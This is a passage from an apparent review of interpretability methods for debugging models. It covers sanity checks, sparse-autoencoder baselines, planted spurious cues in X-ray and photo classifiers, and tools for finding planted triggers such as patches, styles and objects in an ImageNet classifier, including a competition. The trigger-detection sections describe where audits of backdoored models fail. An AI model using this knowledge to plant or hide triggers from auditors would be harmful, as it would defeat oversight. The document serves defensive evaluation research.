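The checks compare a working model with a ruined one, but a detection rate depends on how faulty models differ from sound ones when both work. For example, a heat map method might produce one picture for a random network and a different picture, always the same, for every trained X-ray classifier, whether or not the classifier relies on a tag. The method would pass the weight check, but its user would flag faulty and sound classifiers equally often. A pass therefore doesn't establish the detection rate for any failure class, or even that the rate exceeds the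 false alarm rate.

Failing a sanity check can be more informative than passing one. Randomising a network's upper layers has the same effect as accidentally resetting them, so a method whose maps stay the same after randomisation can't reveal that fault. If the maps stay the same when every training label is shuffled, they are unlikely to reveal that a few labels are wrong. A failed check is weaker evidence that a method can't reveal a network's reliance on a tag, because such a network differs from a sound one in other ways than a random network does.

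When a tool fails a sanity check, the result also applies only to the kind of images and the way of displaying the output that the researchers tested. Showing an Integrated Gradients map as absolute values can hide a change that is obvious when the signs are kept. So failing a check rules out a tool for a class of failures if the check destroys what the fault would alter, uses inputs like the engineer's, and displays the output as she will see it.

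### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models, specifically to the scores they use to judge sparse autoencoders. For one automated score, a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature, and a model then uses that description to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed this score for the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with random weights.

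For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, and the score fell almost to chance. The score can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it can't show whether the structure comes from training. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

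Random layers may preserve the structure of the text. If a layer's input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz with most entries of z equal to zero, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The output is a combination of the same sparse z, which an autoencoder can still recover. Heap and colleagues also found that features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, so a measure of this spread distinguished trained models from random ones, while the automated score did not. The researchers claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that they find nothing in trained models.

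Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder assigns each feature a direction in the space of activations. In the "frozen decoder" baseline, the directions stay random while the encoder learns. In the "frozen encoder" baseline, the encoder's weights stay random while the decoder learns. In the "soft-frozen decoder" baseline, the decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

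The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder copies the activations. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept such as a profession. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language Parisians speak.

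| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the automated description score, the soft-frozen version reached 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure separately, and no single baseline comes close to the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across three layers of two language models, the trained autoencoder did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak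 evidence that the versions are equally good. In another layer of Gemma, every version scored about 0.5 on editing, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that component to about 0.3, editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, although explained variance fell to 0.69. So their main point, that an autoencoder can score fairly well with mostly random directions, still holds for editing and probing. They recommend reading the gap on each measure separately instead of giving one verdict.

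Their experiment with artificial data bears more directly on finding faults. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Real activations may differ, since the artificial features occurred independently of one another. But if the same bias holds in language models, it would matter a great deal to someone looking for a hidden behaviour, because its trigger may be very rare in ordinary text.

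### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises these comparisons. It treats an explanation as an estimate from limited data, like a trial's estimate of a drug's effect, and an interpretability method as the procedure that produces the estimate. Researchers should then report how uncertain the explanation is and test it against an explicit alternative, or null model, such as a network with the same architecture and random weights.

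The test works as follows. A researcher applies the method to the real model and computes a score T for how well the explanation fits. She then repeats the whole procedure on B null models and calculates

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If the real model is no different from the null models, the p-value will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

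The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of BERT. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the representation of each word and survives random layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of a named place from the last layers of Pythia-160m clearly better than from copies in which only the layers above the word representations were random.

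The null model determines what a significant result means. Someone who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a tag would learn most from comparing it with classifiers that perform equally well without the tag. Random networks are easier to produce, but differing significantly from them shows only that the classifier has learned something, which could be the anatomy of the knee. The p-value limits false alarms relative to the chosen null model, but it doesn't give the chance of detecting a fault that is present. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, so an engineer could still use an untested tool to look for leads and then check each one another way.

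Beating a null model also doesn't make an explanation the only one that fits. The paper defines the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D measures the disagreement between two answers. If several explanations have the same lowest error, the data can't decide between them. In the paper's example, a model copies its input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If the only question is what the model outputs for each X, then "the model uses A", "the model uses B" and "the model uses both" all have zero error. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple. Setting A to 1 directly while X is 0 rules out "the model uses B", since the output becomes 1, and doing the same with B rules out "the model uses A". If X stood for a hospital tag, an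 engineer who settled for the first explanation and disabled A would find that the model still relied on the tag through B.

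## Which planted bugs do explanations of image classifiers reveal?

Sanity checks can't supply a detection rate, so researchers also plant bugs and check whether a tool's output reveals them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted several classes of bug to find out which feature attribution methods work for each class. They tested 15 methods from three families. The first family is the gradient and its variants, including Integrated Gradients. The second is SHAP and LIME. LIME hides random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. The third family uses a modified backward pass and includes guided backpropagation and some versions of relevance propagation.

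### Sorting bugs by source

Training looks for parameters θ that minimise a loss L(X_train, Y_train; θ), and the finished model computes f_θ(x_test) for each new input. Adebayo and colleagues classify bugs by the part of this process that contains the defect:

- Data contamination is a defect in the training images or their labels, such as a spurious signal or mislabelled examples.
- Model contamination is a defect in the parameters. For example, a coding error may reset some weights, or keep a layer frozen during training.
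- Test-time contamination is a defect in the input, such as an image of a kind the model never saw in training, or one that someone has preprocessed differently.

The researchers acknowledge that some bugs have several causes and don't fit neatly into one class. The scheme also sorts bugs by cause, whereas an engineer with a faulty model usually starts from a symptom.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

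To plant a spurious signal, the researchers placed every bird in their training photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. They then trained a small network, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, to tell birds from dogs. The network had learned the association, because when it was shown backgrounds without animals, it labeled 97% of them with the animal they had been paired with.

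For 190 images, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with two masks. The first is an ideal map, with all its weight on the background. The second weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second mask on the structural similarity index (SSIM). They conclude that all the methods can identify this bug.

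The second mask is lenient, because a map can match it well just by staying the same when an animal appears in front of the background. An edge detector would do that over most of the picture. On the first mask, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08. One of them, VarGrad, scored highest on the second mask. The comparison also lacks a model without the bug, so nobody can tell how often these maps would highlight the background for a network that ignores it. Yang's earlier benchmark compared attributions between pairs of models for this reason.

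*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, by Zhou, Booth and colleagues, raises a different objection. They found that a network trained on the bird and dog images could classify the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, or both together with high accuracy. A correct map might therefore put some weight on the animal, although the first mask gives it none. And if a map leaves out only the shape of a dog, the network may be using that outline. The objection is weaker against the claim that the background should get some weight, though a test with birds on bamboo would have shown which cue the network follows when the two conflict.

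### Stricter tests with a known cue

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem with their relabelled data, in which only the planted alteration predicts the label. They used photographs of similar bird species and added blurring, dimming, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark to the images in one class. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers then measured the share of each map's total weight that fell in the region F where the alteration could appear:

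Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|

where s_i is the score of pixel i. For these networks the share should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have reached 40%. The methods also detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. A model that labels an X-ray "healthy" because it lacks a hospital's tag would be hard to diagnose from such maps.

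In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021), Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar varied how many cues a model uses. Each image shows a letter and two boxes of different sizes, placed at random on a black background. They trained a network for each of seven rules and checked on new images that it had learned the rule. They counted a saliency map as correct if its overlap with the relevant objects, divided by the area they cover together, exceeded 0.5. When the network relied on one object, most of the ten methods did reasonably well on average, which roughly agrees with the bird and dog result. Performance fell when irrelevant objects were also present.

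No method met the standard for rules that combined objects. One such rule was to answer 1 only if both boxes are present. Another was to go by the small box if the large one is present and by the letter otherwise. Maps for networks with different rules became hard to tell apart. An engineer doesn't know in advance how many cues her model combines, so she can't assume it is an easy case.

Casper and colleagues tested a smaller cue by planting patches in about one in 3,000 training images for an ImageNet classifier. One patch, a smiley face, made the model answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They then ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. The patches covered about 8% of the image, while the sky or bamboo in the 2020 study filled everything around the animal. This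 may partly explain why the results differed, since a diffuse map overlaps more easily with a large background than with a small patch.

### False alarms about watermarks

None of these results shows how often a map highlights a cue that the model doesn't rely on. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the cats and half of the dogs had it, so it carried no information about the label. A third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each version, combining five splits of the data with five random starting points.

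The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that they score a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, was 0.92 on images like those in training but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Yet the heat maps barely showed that they relied on it. Under all three kinds of training, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average weight if the watermark was present and about the average weight if it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% or 3%.

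An R² of 3% is very little for a diagnosis. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random map from a network trained on informative watermarks gives the watermark more weight than a random map from the other kind of network about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was consistent, so averaging over many images might separate the two kinds better, but an engineer would need a comparable network without the bug to know what average to expect.

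A network may have a legitimate use for an uninformative watermark, since it has to discount the extra brightness to recognise the animal underneath. Networks trained only on images without watermarks could not have learned to do this, yet their maps gave the watermark even more weight. The watermark did affect these networks slightly, as their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the images had one. But Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks classified the images about as well as before, yet Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less weight with the watermark than without it. These maps evidently depend heavily on how the computer stores brightness.

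The researchers used the same relevance propagation settings that had exposed the horse tag, and argue that earlier successes need re-examination. In the horse case, though, the maps did distinguish the two classifiers, because only the faulty classifier's maps highlighted the tag. Clark and colleagues' results cover five methods, which don't include the plain gradient, GradCAM or LIME, and use only the magnitudes of the scores.

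Someone who already suspects a particular mark can test for it more simply by comparing the model's accuracy on images with and without it. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model trained with a small marker in the corner of one class's images scored 98% on marked test images and 63% on clean ones. A model trained without the marker scored 83.5% and 86.5%, respectively. The textbook recommends heat maps for catching such a shortcut, provided that the user knows to check for it, but that user could compare accuracies instead.

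### Wrong labels

To test labelling errors, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in the ordinary bird and dog photographs, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They then compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained on it with the wrong label and one from a network trained on it with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps are unlikely to help anyone find the mislabelled images. This makes sense because a heat map shows where the evidence lies, and a network that has memorised "dog" for a picture of a bird may still respond to the bird's pixels.

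Influence functions did better in an early trial. The researchers ranked training images by self-influence, which measures how much an image affects the model's loss on that same image. A mislabelled image tends to rank high, because the rest of the data supports the opposite answer. To find each of 50 mislabelled images, they had to check 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half in a random order. In another trial, they looked at the 86 most influential training images for each of 50 test inputs with a planted background. On average, 91% of these training images had a planted background too, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the training images had one. TCAV, a concept-based method, also gave a promising first result for backgrounds. The researchers caution that both methods need much more testing.

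Heat maps responded to planted backgrounds but hardly at all to flipped labels, although both are forms of data contamination. The source of a bug is therefore a poor guide to which tool will reveal it.

### Reset weights

The model contamination test used VGG-16 and reset its weights layer by layer from the top, as in the original randomisation tests. Guided backpropagation and most other methods that modify the backward pass gave nearly the same maps after the upper layers were reset, as the convergence proof predicts for many of them. The gradient, LIME and SHAP did better.

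This success may have little practical value. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) that resetting weights makes a model's predictions wrong, so anyone who monitors its accuracy will notice. They argue that explanations are useful for models that are right for the wrong reasons, because ordinary performance measures don't detect this problem.

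### Unfamiliar inputs

To study test-time contamination, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST to a network trained on such pictures and to networks trained on handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or ImageNet photographs, then compared the resulting maps. The maps often looked alike. For the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.70 with the digit network and 0.57 with the ImageNet network. But the pixel rankings were unrelated, with correlations of about 0.001 for the digit network and −0.002 for the ImageNet network. Guided backpropagation was an exception, with a rank correlation of 0.51 for the digit network.

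A person inspecting the maps could therefore miss a mismatch that is easy to detect by computer. But that comparison requires a map from a network trained on the right kind of image, and an engineer who had such a network would probably use it instead. The experiment also holds the input fixed and changes the model, while an engineer usually has one model and a stream of new inputs.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria studied a situation closer to hers. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Nobody planted the errors, but the test images came with labels from radiologists or their reports. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false positives. For each decision,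 the researchers computed how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the map's weight inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If a map that falls outside the chest were a warning sign, correct findings should have higher E than false ones. For the convolutional network, a random correct finding scored higher than a random false one 48% of the time at the original hospital, 49% at the second American one and 62% in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better in all three places, at 61% to 69%. Adding E to an error detector based on confidence never improved its AUROC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it lowered the AUROC by 0.023, because maps concentrated on the chest had gone with slightly more errors at the original hospital but went with fewer in Hanoi.

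Both networks' maps had passed the weight randomisation check. For some findings, E did shift from one hospital to another, so it might help reveal that the inputs had changed, but the shift didn't show whether the decisions had become less reliable. Chapagai and colleagues used only this summary of each map, and another might work better. Still, a false positive usually comes from strong evidence for the disease somewhere in the chest, and the map then looks as plausible as it would for a correct finding.

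### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had fine-tuned on ten dog breeds. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

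The model had five versions. One was sound, one had a reset top layer, one had learned from completely random labels, and one had learned each breed against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon. The fifth was the sound model tested on breeds it had never seen. Participants firmly rejected the models with a reset layer or random labels, giving the random-label model a median rating of 1 or 2, and they didn't recommend the model on unseen breeds either. They mainly cited wrong predictions as their reason, and rarely the maps.

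The planted backgrounds produced a different pattern. The table gives median ratings, with means in brackets. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Heat map | Sound model | Planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.9) | 2 (2.4) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.8) | 2 (2.0) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.8) | 3 (3.1) |

Here the test images had the same backgrounds as the training images, so participants could learn little about the bug from the predictions. Most explained their ratings by saying that the map didn't highlight the part they expected. So the paper's summary that people failed to identify defective models from the maps is too sweeping for the gradient and SmoothGrad, though some participants still recommended the faulty model. The summary is accurate for Integrated Gradients, since people who saw those maps rated the faulty model about as highly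 as the sound one.

The study can't show how much the maps helped, because no group worked without them. A tester who sees that every beagle picture shows a canyon might become suspicious even without a map. Participants could also recognise a wrong breed at a glance, and the researchers doubt that people would rely on predictions as much in a field they know less well. A layperson shown knee X-rays, for example, couldn't tell whether the predictions were right.

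### Bugs and methods compared

In the table below, "detected" means the output reflected the planted bug in at least one experiment, and "missed" means the output barely changed. "Misleading" means the output pointed to the wrong conclusion, such as that the classifier relied on a harmless mark. "Early" labels small first trials, and "inconclusive" labels trials without a clear result.

| Planted condition | Gradient and variants | LIME and SHAP | Modified backward pass | TCAV | Influence functions |
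|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on a visible cue | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected (early) | Detected (early) |
| Visible mark that carries no information | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading | Untested | Untested |
| Mislabelled training images | Missed | Missed | Missed | Untested | Detected (early) |
| Reset upper layers | Detected | Detected | Mostly missed | Inconclusive | Untested |
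| Unfamiliar inputs | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading | Untested | Inconclusive |

The first two rows have to be read together, because a method that highlights a watermark whether or not the model relies on it will "detect" every model that does. The second row also covers only a few members of each family. Integrated Gradients is the only method from the gradient family, and Gradient SHAP is the only one from the LIME and SHAP family.

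No entry gives a detection rate across models. Three of the four original experiments used small networks or small images, and each planted one example of its bug in one dataset. The results for sky and bamboo backgrounds don't show that a method will find a faint tag in a large X-ray model, and the results for small patches suggest that it may not.

The tests also gave each method images that could reveal the bug. In the bird and dog experiment, every image contained the planted cue. Idahl and colleagues planted a rarer cue in a set of film reviews by removing every negative review that contained the word "movie". The resulting model's accuracy fell to 47.5% on test reviews with that word, about the same as guessing, but fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected. Someone who inspected explanations for 20 random reviews would have less than a 50% chance of seeing one that could reveal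 the bug.

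## Can a tool reveal a failure nobody suspected?

In most of the tests with planted bugs, the images contained the cue and the researchers knew where to look for it. The engineer with the knee X-rays has neither advantage. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked whether explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal if the user doesn't know what the signal is.

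### Known and unknown signals

The researchers trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the images of one class. The signal was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They separated faulty models (above 0.85) from normal ones (below 0.1) by the spurious score, which is how often adding the signal switches a model's answer to that class. The researchers then made three comparisons:

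- Known-signal detection compares a faulty model's explanation of an image that contains the signal with an ideal explanation, which highlights only the signal.
- Cause for concern, the measure for an unsuspected signal, compares the explanations of a faulty and a normal model on images without it.
- False alarm compares the two models' explanations of images that contain the signal. If they are similar, the tool may incriminate the normal model too.

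For heat maps, the measure of similarity is SSIM. The table gives results for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag but not the blur, and they also tended to mark the tag for normal models. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal models resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than those of faulty models did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag.

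Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The cause-for-concern figure of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this, but the gradient's 0.37 counts as weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so its maps did differ between faulty and normal models. However, gradient maps are noisy, and those of two normal models with different random starting points might differ just as much. The researchers could have checked this, because they trained five models of each kind.

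The concept-based method TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those signals as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, the scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models. A related method, ACE, generates concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping them. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

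Influence functions responded to all three signals. When the test image contained a signal, they ranked more training images with that signal near the top for a faulty model than for a normal one. But the user has to choose a test image that contains the signal. The top-ranked images for a faulty model also belonged more often to the test image's class, which could give an engineer false confidence in the model.

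### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on the five-point scale from the group's 2020 study of planted bugs, where 5 means "definitely". About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. Unlike the 2020 study, this one had a control group that saw only the model's predictions. The table gives median ratings.

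| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. But all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the control group in each case. People shown influence functions were just as cautious about the normal model. Those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the normal model a point higher than the faulty one, so these explanations may have helped a little.

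Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. This may be because each TCAV score is labeled with a concept, while someone looking at a heat map has to work out what the bright area represents.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often contain information about unknown signals, but in a form people can't see. They also criticise the earlier measures. When they replaced heat maps with pure noise, it scored 0.965 for known-signal detection and 0.996 for cause for concern, compared with 1.000 and 0.991 for an ideal heat map method. These two measures therefore barely distinguish a perfect tool from a useless one.

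Their own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score (EDS), replaces the user with a classifier network. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal image models. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal model. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

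The idea comes from information theory. Before the network receives an explanation, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the model is faulty. The lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, in bits, is

1 − D_JS(P_faulty, P_normal)

where the two P's are the distributions of explanations from faulty and normal models. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers often fall well short of this optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. With equal numbers of faulty and normal models, accuracy has a simple relation to the rates an engineer needs:

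detection rate − false alarm rate = 2 × EDS − 1

An EDS of 0.80 thus means that the detection rate is 60 percentage points above the false alarm rate, for a single explanation.

The researchers used two sets of artificial images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid ones). The signals were a small square in a corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the network's accuracy on images that lack the signal and belong to a class the signal didn't mark, which is the case most like the engineer's.

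| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 59% | 69% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Influential training examples | 86% | 83% | 71% | 62% | 84% | 65% |
| Extracted concepts | 58% | 60% | 65% | 56% | 64% | 57% |

On 3dshapes, heat maps without any obvious sign of the signal were enough to identify faulty models almost perfectly.

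The two papers differ mainly in what information was available for interpreting the explanations. Participants in the user study had one model and their own idea of what a good explanation looks like. The network was trained on 140 labelled models, 70 of which had exactly the fault it was meant to detect. So the signal was unknown only in the sense that the network wasn't given its location. An engineer who could build such a collection would already have a particular signal in mind. A harder test would train the network on squares and stripes, then test it on noise.

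Still, the result matters to the engineer because it means people can miss a fault even when the tool's output contains evidence of it, so a better way of reading the output could raise the detection rate. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this without any labelled faults by clustering their heat maps.

### Triggers that the dataset lacks

An engineer's images may not contain the trigger. A heat map can't mark a fork in a photograph without one, an influence ranking returns only training images she has, and TCAV needs examples of the concept. If a faulty model and a healthy one process every image in her dataset identically, then by the invariance argument, no tool limited to that dataset can tell them apart. In practice, planting a trigger may slightly change how a model processes ordinary images. A tool's output could therefore contain a trace of the fault, but it wouldn't show her what the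 trigger is.

For this reason, Casper and colleagues tested tools that construct their own images. The triggers in their ImageNet classifier were four patches such as the smiley face, four styles that repaint the whole photograph in a texture such as elephant skin, and four everyday objects. They had already tried 16 attribution methods on images with a patch, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, consistently beat an edge detector.

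The nine synthesis tools received no images containing the triggers. Some of the best tools adjust an image generator rather than individual pixels, which tends to produce more recognisable objects. Another, SNAFUE, takes such artificial patches and searches about 265,000 patches from real photographs for those that cause similar activations in the model.

For each tool, 100 people looked at the resulting pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools.

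| Trigger | Type | Trigger changed the model's answer | Identified with all nine tools | Identified with the best single tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | 96% | 70% | 97% |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Green star | Patch | 98% | 55% | 73% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92% | 35% | 69% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98% | 12% | 35% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 4% | 43% |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96% | 7% | 45% |
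| Wood grain | Style | 82% | 7% | 26% |
| Fork | Object | 31% | 88% | 98% |
| Apple | Object | 39% | 94% | 97% |
| Sandwich | Object | 37% | 96% | 100% |
| Donut | Object | 43% | 45% | 86% |

On average, people identified 49% of the triggers with all nine tools and 47% with the best single tool. Stronger triggers were not reliably easier to find. The styles almost always changed the model's answer, yet people with all nine tools did worse than guessing on them. The objects changed the answer less than half the time, and people found three of the four easily. An engineer could have partly predicted this from how the tools work, since several of them search only for patches and a style covers the whole image.

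Results for a single tool were much harder to predict. People shown pictures from one of the generator-based tools identified the sandwich 100% of the time and the apple 96%, but the fork only 1%. The last column of the table is optimistic because it shows the best tool for each trigger, chosen after the results were known. "Everyday objects" is too broad a failure class for a forecast about one tool.

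The test was also easier than discovering a fault, because the researchers aimed each tool at the class that the trigger produced and always included the right answer among the eight options. An engineer would have to examine all 1,000 classes and think of the answer herself. The survey included no classes without a planted trigger, so it can't measure the false alarm rate.

SNAFUE found some failures that nobody had planted. For example, pasting a picture of a cat into a photograph of a photocopier could make another ImageNet classifier label the photograph "printer". But when the researchers looked for real patches that would make the model mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 worked on at least half of the images.

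### The competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest in which an entry by Yun and colleagues, based on an improved image generator, beat the 49% record. A second challenge was closer to discovery, because the classifier contained four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Entrants knew these were natural features and had one guess for each. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, two entries found all four, two found three and one found only the spoon.

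Yun and colleagues submitted one of the two perfect entries. The other, TextCAVs by Angus Nicolson, is a version of TCAV that needs the name of a concept instead of example images. It tests a long list of words and keeps those that affect a class more strongly in the faulty model than in a normal ImageNet model. The entry by Yun and colleagues also used differences from a normal model, so both methods depend on having one for comparison, and an engineer may not.

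Another entry shows why synthesis can miss a trigger even when it searches the right class. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the output for a class tended to bring out the class's ordinary features, which obscured the trigger. They changed the objective to reduce this effect but couldn't remove it entirely.

Style triggers remained hard to identify. Moore and Shriver generated captions for the images their method produced, and the caption for the clownfish trigger was correct. The caption for the elephant skin style described a plate of food with bananas, and that trigger made the model answer "ice cream". The caption for the jaguar style described a dog standing in grass, and that trigger made the model answer "vizsla", a breed of dog. The captions may therefore reflect the model's answers more than the triggers.

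### Comparison with normal models

If an engineer does have normal models, she can ask whether a new model's explanations look unusual beside theirs. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 12 normal ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting points, and 24 anomalous ones. For each image, they calculated an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the model's picture to the normal models' pictures) / (average distance among the normal models' pictures)

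An anomalous model counted as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of all 12 normal models. Another normal model would have about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring higher than those 12, so the false alarm rate is probably around 8% or somewhat higher.

The tests covered four attribution methods and caricatures, which are synthetic images that exaggerate what one layer of the network responds to in a photograph. The table gives the number of models detected.

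| Method | Stark anomalies (10 models) | Hidden trigger (6) | Number in the corner (4) | Trained on blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stark anomalies, such as training on very noisy images, usually lower a model's accuracy, so an engineer would notice most of them without a tool. The other anomalies are subtle because they affect only certain inputs. In the "number in the corner" models, some or all of the training images had their class number printed in the corner. No method detected the model trained on blurred faces or any model trained without images from one of the classes. The counts for hidden triggers are less certain. When Denain and Steinhardt used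 a different network to measure the distance between pictures, guided backpropagation detected one of the six models instead of four.

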